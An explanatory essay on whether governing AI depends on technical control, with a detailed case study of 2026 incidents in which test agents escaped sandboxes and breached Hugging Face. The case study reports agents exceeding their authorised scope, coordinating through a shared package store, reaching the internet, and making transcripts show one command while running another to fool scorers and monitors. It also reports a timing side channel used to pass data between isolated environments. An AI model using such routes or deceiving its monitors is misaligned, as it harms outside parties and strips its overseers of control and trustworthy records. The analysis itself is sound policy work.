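# Does governing AI require that AI systems can be technically controlled?

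## The claim, the reply and how to test them

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and working rules that states, companies and international organisations use to steer how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). It includes statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, court rulings on who pays for harm, export rules for computer chips, and company procedures for deciding whether to release a product. Some people who study AI governance hold that none of these arrangements can make AI safe unless AI systems reliably stay within the limits that people set for them. Others reply that states have always governed machines by governing the people who make and run them, and that AI is no exception.

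The disagreement matters more as companies put AI agents to work. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools with little human direction. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), legal researchers in London, explain that the user sets the goal, while the agent chooses the means, changes them as new information comes in, uses other AI systems as assistants and carries out transactions itself. When software only presents an analysis, a person still decides whether to act on it. An agent can act without a person making that decision, and Reed and colleagues ask whether rules written for human decision-makers still work when it does.

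### Governance, control and alignment

A state can change what people do with AI by making them pay for harm, requiring a licence, restricting the chips they buy, or deterring another state with threats. The word "lever" covers all of these.

"Control" has two meanings in this debate. Technical control is the ability to monitor an AI system, keep it within set limits, correct it and stop it. Institutional control exists when identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to limit or stop a system. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and adds that institutional control depends on technical control but cannot guarantee it. A company may have a working off switch but no employee with the authority to press it, or a safety director with full authority over a system that does not respond.

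In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for measures that engineers and managers take before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for review after the event and for policy decisions. An alarm that flags odd behaviour is oversight, but it prevents harm only if somebody can then step in, so preventive oversight depends on control. Control in turn requires either that someone has defined in advance what the system may do or that a person judges its actions as they happen. Defining limits in advance is routine for a fuel-injector pump, because its designers can write down every condition that matters. It is harder for a general-purpose system whose surroundings change and whose range of action has no fixed bounds. Manheim and Homewood think it far from clear that anyone will ever have robust control of frontier models, those at or near the highest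 level of general capability of their time.

Alignment is separate from control, and people can control a system that isn't aligned. An aligned system has the aims its makers intended, while a misaligned one acts against the intent of its developer or user. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) describes control measures as a backstop that limits the harm a misaligned model can do, and helps people deactivate it, when tests have failed to reveal the misalignment. Corrigibility, which means that a model doesn't resist its developers' attempts to correct it, is a trait of the model, whereas control measures are arrangements around it. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies this thinking to agents by proposing that every action with an effect in the world, such as writing a database entry or sending a message, pass through an enforced checkpoint, regardless of how training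 has shaped the model's outputs. It treats such checkpoints as necessary but not sufficient for good governance.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Manheim and Homewood count training a model to refuse certain requests as control, because developers do it before release to prevent failures. But a user can undo that training by retraining the model.

### The control thesis

The control thesis is that no institutional arrangement can work unless AI systems reliably stay within designed limits. A lecture at Gresham College (2026) included a short version of it, that people cannot control or govern a system they cannot read.

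1. Institutions govern AI by placing duties on the people who build, supply or run it.
2. A duty changes what happens only if the people under it are able to do what it requires.
3. What a duty about AI requires is that a system stay within certain limits.
4. People can see to that only if they have technical control of the system.
5. So where technical control is missing, no institution can govern AI.

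The conclusion is conditional. To make it a warning, a defender must also claim that technical control is missing now or will be missing once systems become more capable.

Reed and colleagues supply the best legal support for the premise about ability. Regulators assign responsibility on the assumption that the people in charge of an activity can predict its risks and take measures against them. Agents weaken both abilities, because their behaviour is hard to foresee and nobody can get a reliable account of why an agent acted as it did. The law could treat an agent like a hired representative or a machine and hold its user responsible, but Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility in those cases also depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took. (Strict liability, under which a person pays for harm regardless of how much care they took, is an exception.) Reed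 and colleagues claim much less than the control thesis. They think regulators can still hold firms responsible for autonomous systems, but that it may become unworkable to do so on the ground that people could have foreseen the risk and controlled it.

Writers who think governing AI requires technical control make different claims. The strong version is that no governance measure works without it. The partial version is that only some measures need it. The prohibition version is that governance measures can work on a technology nobody can control, but only by forbidding it.

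The strong version needs an argument that covers every lever, and Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) comes close to one. Rost argues that overseers must be able to evaluate independently what they oversee, and that they no longer can once a system's capabilities exceed theirs. But Rost's ratings of six arrangements against six criteria, covering cases from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories, gave mixed results. The most consistent strain was on legitimacy and protection from arbitrary power, which require overseers to follow a system's reasoning. The capacity to correct or halt a system depended more on the quality of the institution, and people can halt a system from outside without understanding it. The ratings tentatively favour the partial version, though they are one analyst's, and Rost acknowledges that six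 cases cannot separate the effect of powerful systems from the effect of weak institutions.

System prompts are an example of that version. They are standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that developers place above the user's input. People who want to govern AI through them assume that a system will follow a rule written into its prompt, but *Prompt Governance?* (2026) finds that the technical evidence does not consistently support this. A law that prescribed the wording of system prompts would fail to the extent that models did not follow them, whereas a law that required a licence to sell the product would not depend on the wording.

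*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is representative of the prohibition version. Aguirre proposes banning uncontrollable artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in all areas and AI that far exceeds them), while building many other kinds of AI and the institutions to manage them. Some advocates of such a ban argue that nobody could control superintelligence.

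### The reply: govern the people who build and run AI

The opposing claim, the developer-governance view, is that states can govern AI by governing those who build, supply and run it. The Wilson Center's *Governing AI* gives an early version of this view, saying that AI governance, "at least for now", is about managing those who create and deploy the systems. The qualification "at least for now" is important because the statement was about AI that worked only on narrow, well-specified problems.

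Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a much fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but dispute that capability must turn into power. In their account, capability gives a system power over its surroundings, and that power leads to loss of control, meaning that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. People who fear superintelligence tend to see little hope of blocking the step from capability to power, so they focus on aligning systems that already have power. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene at that earlier step, where organisations decide what a system may access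 or act on.

The means they propose are mostly ordinary engineering. They give little weight to leaving safety to the model's own judgement or to having a person approve every action. They expect such approval to turn into rubber-stamping or to lose out to cheaper, less safe competitors. Between those extremes, they list audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt operations past a set threshold, designs that make actions reversible, and the security principle of "least privilege", under which a program gets access only to what its task needs. They look outside the model partly because harm often depends on context the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords. Email filters and browser protections can still catch the phishing.

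Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have a business reason to control their AI, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors, and that regulation can fill the gaps. Firms in the American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators made them bear the cost. In the essay's main AI example, self-driving cars, Cruise deployed more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety outcomes, and fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these pressures worked less well on social media, partly because it is hard to trace a harm back to a product.

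In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stated the safety claim more bluntly, writing that control without alignment is possible, does not seem particularly hard, and needs no scientific breakthroughs. Their reply to the control thesis is that technical control is available and that much of it is outside the model, where institutions can require it. They do not claim that institutions can manage without technical control. If they are right, the control thesis could be true and still give little cause for alarm. Defenders of developer governance need a different argument if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the engineering.

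*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the engineering claim that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of misalignment. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero, and they rely mainly on defences elsewhere in society to contain it. According to a footnote to the guide, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively. Newer evidence includes a July 2026 press report, cited by Reed and colleagues, that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform on its own.

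Kapoor and Narayanan also oppose some policies that act on developers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue against licensing regimes for releases and against restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter. They say that rivals can match leading capabilities within months, and that a policy that relies on a single chokepoint is brittle. They prefer to build resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws, or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The developer-governance view is broader than their version of it, since someone who wants strict licences for AI companies holds it too.

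### Making a system safe, or doing without it

One reply avoids the engineering question by disputing the premise that a duty about AI requires a system to stay within limits. A person can usually meet such a duty by abstaining, which means not building a system, not releasing it or switching it off. Suppose a law holds a bank responsible for every unauthorised payment that its AI agent sends. The bank can comply by making the agent reliable, which requires technical control, or by not using the agent. A state that can get people to abstain can therefore limit the use of a technology that nobody knows how to make safe. For example, the regulator that took away Cruise's licence did not need to know how to make a driverless car drive well.

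The strong version of the control thesis is that no lever works without control, so one lever that works through abstention is enough to refute it. The existence of such a lever doesn't show that states can govern AI well.

Abstention sometimes has technical requirements. A company that never trains a model needs no control over it, but one that trains a model and decides not to release it must still contain it while staff test it. To withdraw an agent that is already running, the operator (the person or organisation that set it running and can normally stop it) needs a working way to stop it, which is one element of technical control. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, switching off its own copy does not stop the copies that others are running.

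Selective abstention is harder. A regulator who wants firms to hold back dangerous systems and release safe ones must be able to tell them apart, and Rost notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. If nobody can tell which systems will stay within limits, a rule to run only controllable systems becomes a ban on that whole class. The partial version of the thesis then approaches the prohibition version, and the practical questions are how much people would have to give up and whether all the relevant parties would comply. A firm that depends on a system for its income has a strong incentive to take the chance that it will stay within limits.

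### Five questions for any lever

How much a lever needs from the technology depends on its details, and five questions bring those out.

1. Whose conduct does the lever act on? Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more deployers adapt it, a user puts it to work, and a recipient who had no part in any of this experiences the result. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. Users know the use but may never learn of the weaknesses. A duty can easily land on someone who has only half the knowledge needed to meet it.

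2. What must that person be able to do in order to comply? Reed and colleagues compared British rules for online platforms and for financial services, data protection law and the EU's AI Act. All of them expect firms to identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures and correct them. Monitoring and correcting a system are technical control under another name. A rule against operating without a licence asks for much less, since anyone can obey it by staying out of the business.

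3. What must the state be able to see? COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque only because its maker keeps the method a trade secret, and Rost observes that an order to disclose it would let any trained reviewer check it. Full access to a frontier model's parameters and training logs does not give overseers the same assurance. It is easier to see whether a firm is running a system at all than to see whether the system is safe, though even that can be difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, and they see no physical bottleneck of that kind for AI.

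4. Does the lever act before harm becomes irreversible? Manheim and Homewood class liability as remedial, along with appeals and the correction of past mistakes. The prospect of paying damages can still change conduct in advance, provided that the person expects a court to catch up with them and has enough to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor think that measures based on predicting risk suit AI poorly, because it is so hard to establish the risks before deployment. That is a reasonable position on harms from which a society can recover and learn, and a much weaker one on harms that it cannot undo.

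5. What happens if the system works against its operator? Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, among them the ability to examine a system's internals. If that examination misses something and the operator can no longer stop the system, a fine or a court order reaches a person who is unable to comply. The penalty may still deter the next operator from starting such a system, but it does nothing about the one already running.

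## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI had built the models, was running them itself and could switch them off, conditions under which agents ought to be easiest to keep within limits.

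Most of the facts come from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on what its agents did and how its staff responded. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which focuses on the agents' conduct. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days on OpenAI's premises.

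### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a vulnerability in a program that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to METR, the agents were told to use only the named vulnerability and that they would fail if they used any other approach. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

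Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. The agent could still fetch software packages from Artifactory, an internal store that the agents shared. About 95% of the agents later involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

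Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken with the named vulnerability. In OpenAI's runs, 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join in the longer they worked on a task.

### From the first notes to the break-in

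Agents had been misusing the package store since the spring. OpenAI's narrative starts in May, but its table of events puts the first stray file on 20 April. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file that its task required, and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others came across such notes and added their own, until the store served as a message board. They needed no security flaw for this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By 26 May agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the store. (The introduction to OpenAI's report dates their internet access from 8 July, which is when they regained it after repairs.)

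On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, switched to a rebuilt copy on 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. METR's report gives both 7 and 8 July as the start of the new runs, but METR's first transcripts begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, so the earlier date is right. Agents regained internet access shortly after midnight.

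OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, posted on what became the main message board to ask for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents coordinated the others and handed out work. They also recruited agents that had almost used up their computing budgets to carry out experiments likely to ruin those agents' runs.

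On 10 July an agent found login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet (OpenAI counts 14 sets, while METR mentions two) and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal confidential data. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

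At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers to their tasks, but METR thinks most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In METR's rough classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, that was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR's account fits the sequence of events better, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit it because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym ran no such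 check, so they could have passed without breaking into Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions before the break-in, and again on 19 July.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
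| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An administrator-level compromise of the store, found after the outage | Rebuilt the store, closed the flaws they knew of, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving the store's access rights | Began stopping all ExploitGym runs the same day |

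Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Poor communication was part of the problem. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it on 5 and 6 July. Staff could still have stopped the tests at that time, and this was a failure of what Rosenbacke and colleagues call institutional control. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also defining who has the authority to decide on a pause.

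Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, nine days after the break-in began, and made the matter public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

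### An early warning or corporate misconduct

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief dated 21 September 2026 from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of how people could lose control of AI. The UN General Assembly set up the panel and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio says researchers had long expected people to lose control of AI if a system had a goal its makers did not intend, was capable enough to pursue it, and was in an environment that did not prevent it from doing so. In his view, all three conditions came together in a real system in the summer of 2026.

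The panel concedes that the immediate lesson is about neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more worried that agents trained with today's methods may develop goals that nobody gave them, and may deliberately break safety instructions and hide it. It therefore argues that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control agents, particularly more capable ones that can understand safeguards and plan around them. It does not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is. The panel does not hold the control thesis, since it reviews incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards from other industries as options for governments, and doubts only that they will be enough.

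Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject this account in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did what its makers had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and does not enforce its norms. They say the brief draws attention away from the people who built and ran the system, and from their incentives to neglect security, by presenting this as a problem inside the model.

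They also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives, because a language model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and input. The brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" don't imply a humanlike mind, but it then describes agents that "willingly" risked their own reward for the group.

Tucker and colleagues say that liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives sufficient grounds for action, without relying on disputed forecasts of catastrophe. The brief had expressed more doubt about liability, citing the difficulty of proving causation, defining reasonable care for advanced AI, and covering losses too large for one firm.

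### What ordinary security would have prevented

The record supports much of the case against OpenAI. The company ran models trained to be persistent, with their cyber safeguards off, on tasks that consisted of breaking into software. An attack on the test environment was foreseeable, yet the agents shared one login to a store that was not built to keep its users apart and that had a route to the internet. On 20 July OpenAI cut off its research sandboxes' outbound network access and then removed the store from them. It could have done the same in May, though this would have somewhat hindered research that needed software packages.

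Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over the store as administrators. It had repaired the flaws it found without working out what the agents had done with them. The clean-up after the break-in was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a stolen key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used them to become administrators again. Security advisers, in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), also point to gaps in monitoring and governance.

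OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts, but had used it mainly for internal coding. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the scope of METR's review excluded the safeguards.

Several of the flaws the agents used were unknown to the store's manufacturer, so patching quickly could not have removed them. Good security practice allows for this by putting several independent barriers in an attacker's way. OpenAI draws the same lesson, and says that least privilege and the separation of systems remain as vital as ever. The panel's claim that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" goes further than the evidence supports, because OpenAI had not fully applied that model.

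### What came from the agents

Better security would have contained the agents, but weak security doesn't explain why hundreds of them joined an attack that nobody had ordered. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later evidence contradicts Fortune's claim that the AI did not know. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Over 90% of the agents already established on the board still joined in. METR found one that declined altogether. It found three to six that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

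The employee's remark is better supported. One agent refrained from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset.

The warning from Tucker and colleagues about such texts has some merit. METR had to delegate most of its reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and says it cannot rule out that the model misled it. This weakens the findings about motives. The evidence for the intrusion itself does not depend on those findings, since OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare the credentials and accounts from their separate investigations. The fact that these agents had clear instructions and did not follow them is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on written instructions to an agent.

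OpenAI traced part of this conduct to its own training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program it could not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. The rate of unauthorised probing rose across one of the training runs behind the internal model. This supports the claim that the company had built the system to behave as it did, but only in a limited sense, because OpenAI had not meant to teach this and measured the trend only when it reviewed its records after the incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. A company can still be to blame for training a misaligned model, for failing to notice, and for running it in an insecure sandbox.

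The agents' tampering with records is more worrying in the long run because the repairs rely so heavily on monitoring. The agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR was reading transcripts that OpenAI had supplied as genuine. The cases METR found were small tests, the preparatory steps stayed visible, and the agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automatic scorer. METR adds that it might have missed subtler cases.

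OpenAI also found evidence that controls outside the model can work. In preliminary experiments, it gave the model the software and system prompt from its commercial coding agent, and the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by more than 99%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of result. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself after the break-in, and part of the effect came from a prompt that another model might not follow.

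The events of 19 July are the best test of the panel's point about assurance. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The shutdown worked, and OpenAI's report describes no attempt by the agents to prevent it. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload on that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. In terms of the panel's definition of loss of control, OpenAI could no longer constrain its agents but could still stop them. Nothing in the record shows that OpenAI could stop agents that tried to keep running.

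### Similar incidents

Other AI companies have had the same problem. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, Anthropic had described agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed the three breaches on 30 July. They came from misconfigured tests going back to April, so at least three months passed before the earliest became public. At OpenAI, eight weeks passed between 26 May, when staff noticed agents on the internet without permission, and the first public statement. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious.

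### The five questions

1. Whose conduct would a rule act on? It would act on OpenAI's alone. The company was developer, deployer and user at once, so the divided knowledge that Reed and colleagues describe was not an obstacle. Hugging Face was a recipient that had no part in the test.

2. What would OpenAI have had to be able to do? A duty to contain the agents would have required technical control that it turned out not to have. A duty to suspend tests after a serious compromise would have required only a decision, and staff could have taken it on 27 June or 5 July.

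3. What would the state have had to see? It would have needed a view of research inside the company, because a rule that applied only on release would never have reached the internal model. A duty to report the attack would not have helped before 20 July, when OpenAI itself found out. Outside scrutiny depended on OpenAI's consent. Fortune (2026) says that the company limited METR to 7 to 13 July; METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts it read came from the later dates. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report.

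4. Would the lever have acted before the harm became irreversible? Hugging Face could replace credentials and rebuild machines, but it could not be sure of recovering every copy of its private data. Damages, whoever might owe them, would come after that. A suspension on 5 July would have come six days before the break-in.

5. What happens if the system works against its operator? These agents evaded OpenAI's limits and tampered with its records in pursuit of a test score, and they still stopped when staff shut down the runs. A legal duty to stop them would have worked on 19 July because OpenAI was still able to obey it.

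## Developers that stopped their own training and releases in 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI voluntarily stopped several kinds of work on its most capable models. Anthropic halted some of its work in August, and OpenAI stopped again in September. Neither company could be sure its agents would stay within limits, so the pauses are evidence on whether a developer in that position can hold off such work, and for how long.

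### OpenAI's pauses in August

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

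OpenAI's reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This level of capability is "Critical" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

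OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs but judged Astra safe enough to release. Part of its evidence came from decoy tests built on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI had to judge whether its controls worked before restarting, whereas it had been able to stop without knowing much about how Astra would behave.

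OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company declining to release a model that it could not reliably control. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans for a public release in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

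### The September pause and how it ended

OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it found a gap in the network filtering on 20 September, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved. The agent had been looking for information about a person with a search tool that was supposed to give it only a stored copy of the web. When the tool returned irrelevant results, the agent looked for another way out and found the gap. It did this even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

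NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic switch failed to trigger and that staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's new rule allows 30 minutes for severe alerts, so if this alert was severe, staff took five times as long as the rule allows. Before the shutdown, the agent had reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a question about France and sent 18 requests for help.

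The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended its pause and resumed training on 1 October, then announced this on 23 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counts from the day of the incident, although it decided on the wider pause somewhat later.

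Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In one experiment, described in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, agents in separate environments with no network connection passed information through tiny differences in processor timing. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws. It now trains its frontier models without internet access because of the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. This is a narrower form of abstention, since the company keeps training but gives up a method it does not trust itself to control.

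Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed all the repairs. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the patches.

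According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic found its three breaches by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, and later reported a fourth. Its pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### Competition and the pledge that Anthropic dropped

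The training pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI said even its short ones came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Stopping for a year would be a far greater sacrifice. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone could fall years behind its rivals without making anyone safer. Investors add to the pressure to keep training. The paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments stretching years ahead.

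Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. The change came in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules for increasingly capable models. Semafor (2026) reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. But companies are most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so the promise no longer applies when it is most needed. Anthropic still halted some work six months later, which suggests that a company will make a short, limited pause without a pledge, though the pledge would have mattered for a long one.

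Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued for slowing the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is his personal estimate, and he gives no calculation for it.

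Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing down rather than halting. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He believes today's models are capable enough for that research, so an extra year or two would be useful. On this view, slowing down gives people time to achieve technical control but does not replace it.

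In a November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop, but Anthropic alone would make that judgment.

Amodei also concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence draws others into racing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, given that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

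The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to show when pausing is rational. Two rivals weigh the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the chance that there is nothing to win. Depending on these values, both pause, both race, both would rather pause but distrust each other, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up. The article places Amodei's essay in the last situation because he assumes that China will not stop. In the model, that situation ends when the trailing side comes to fear a catastrophe more.

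### Slowing down together

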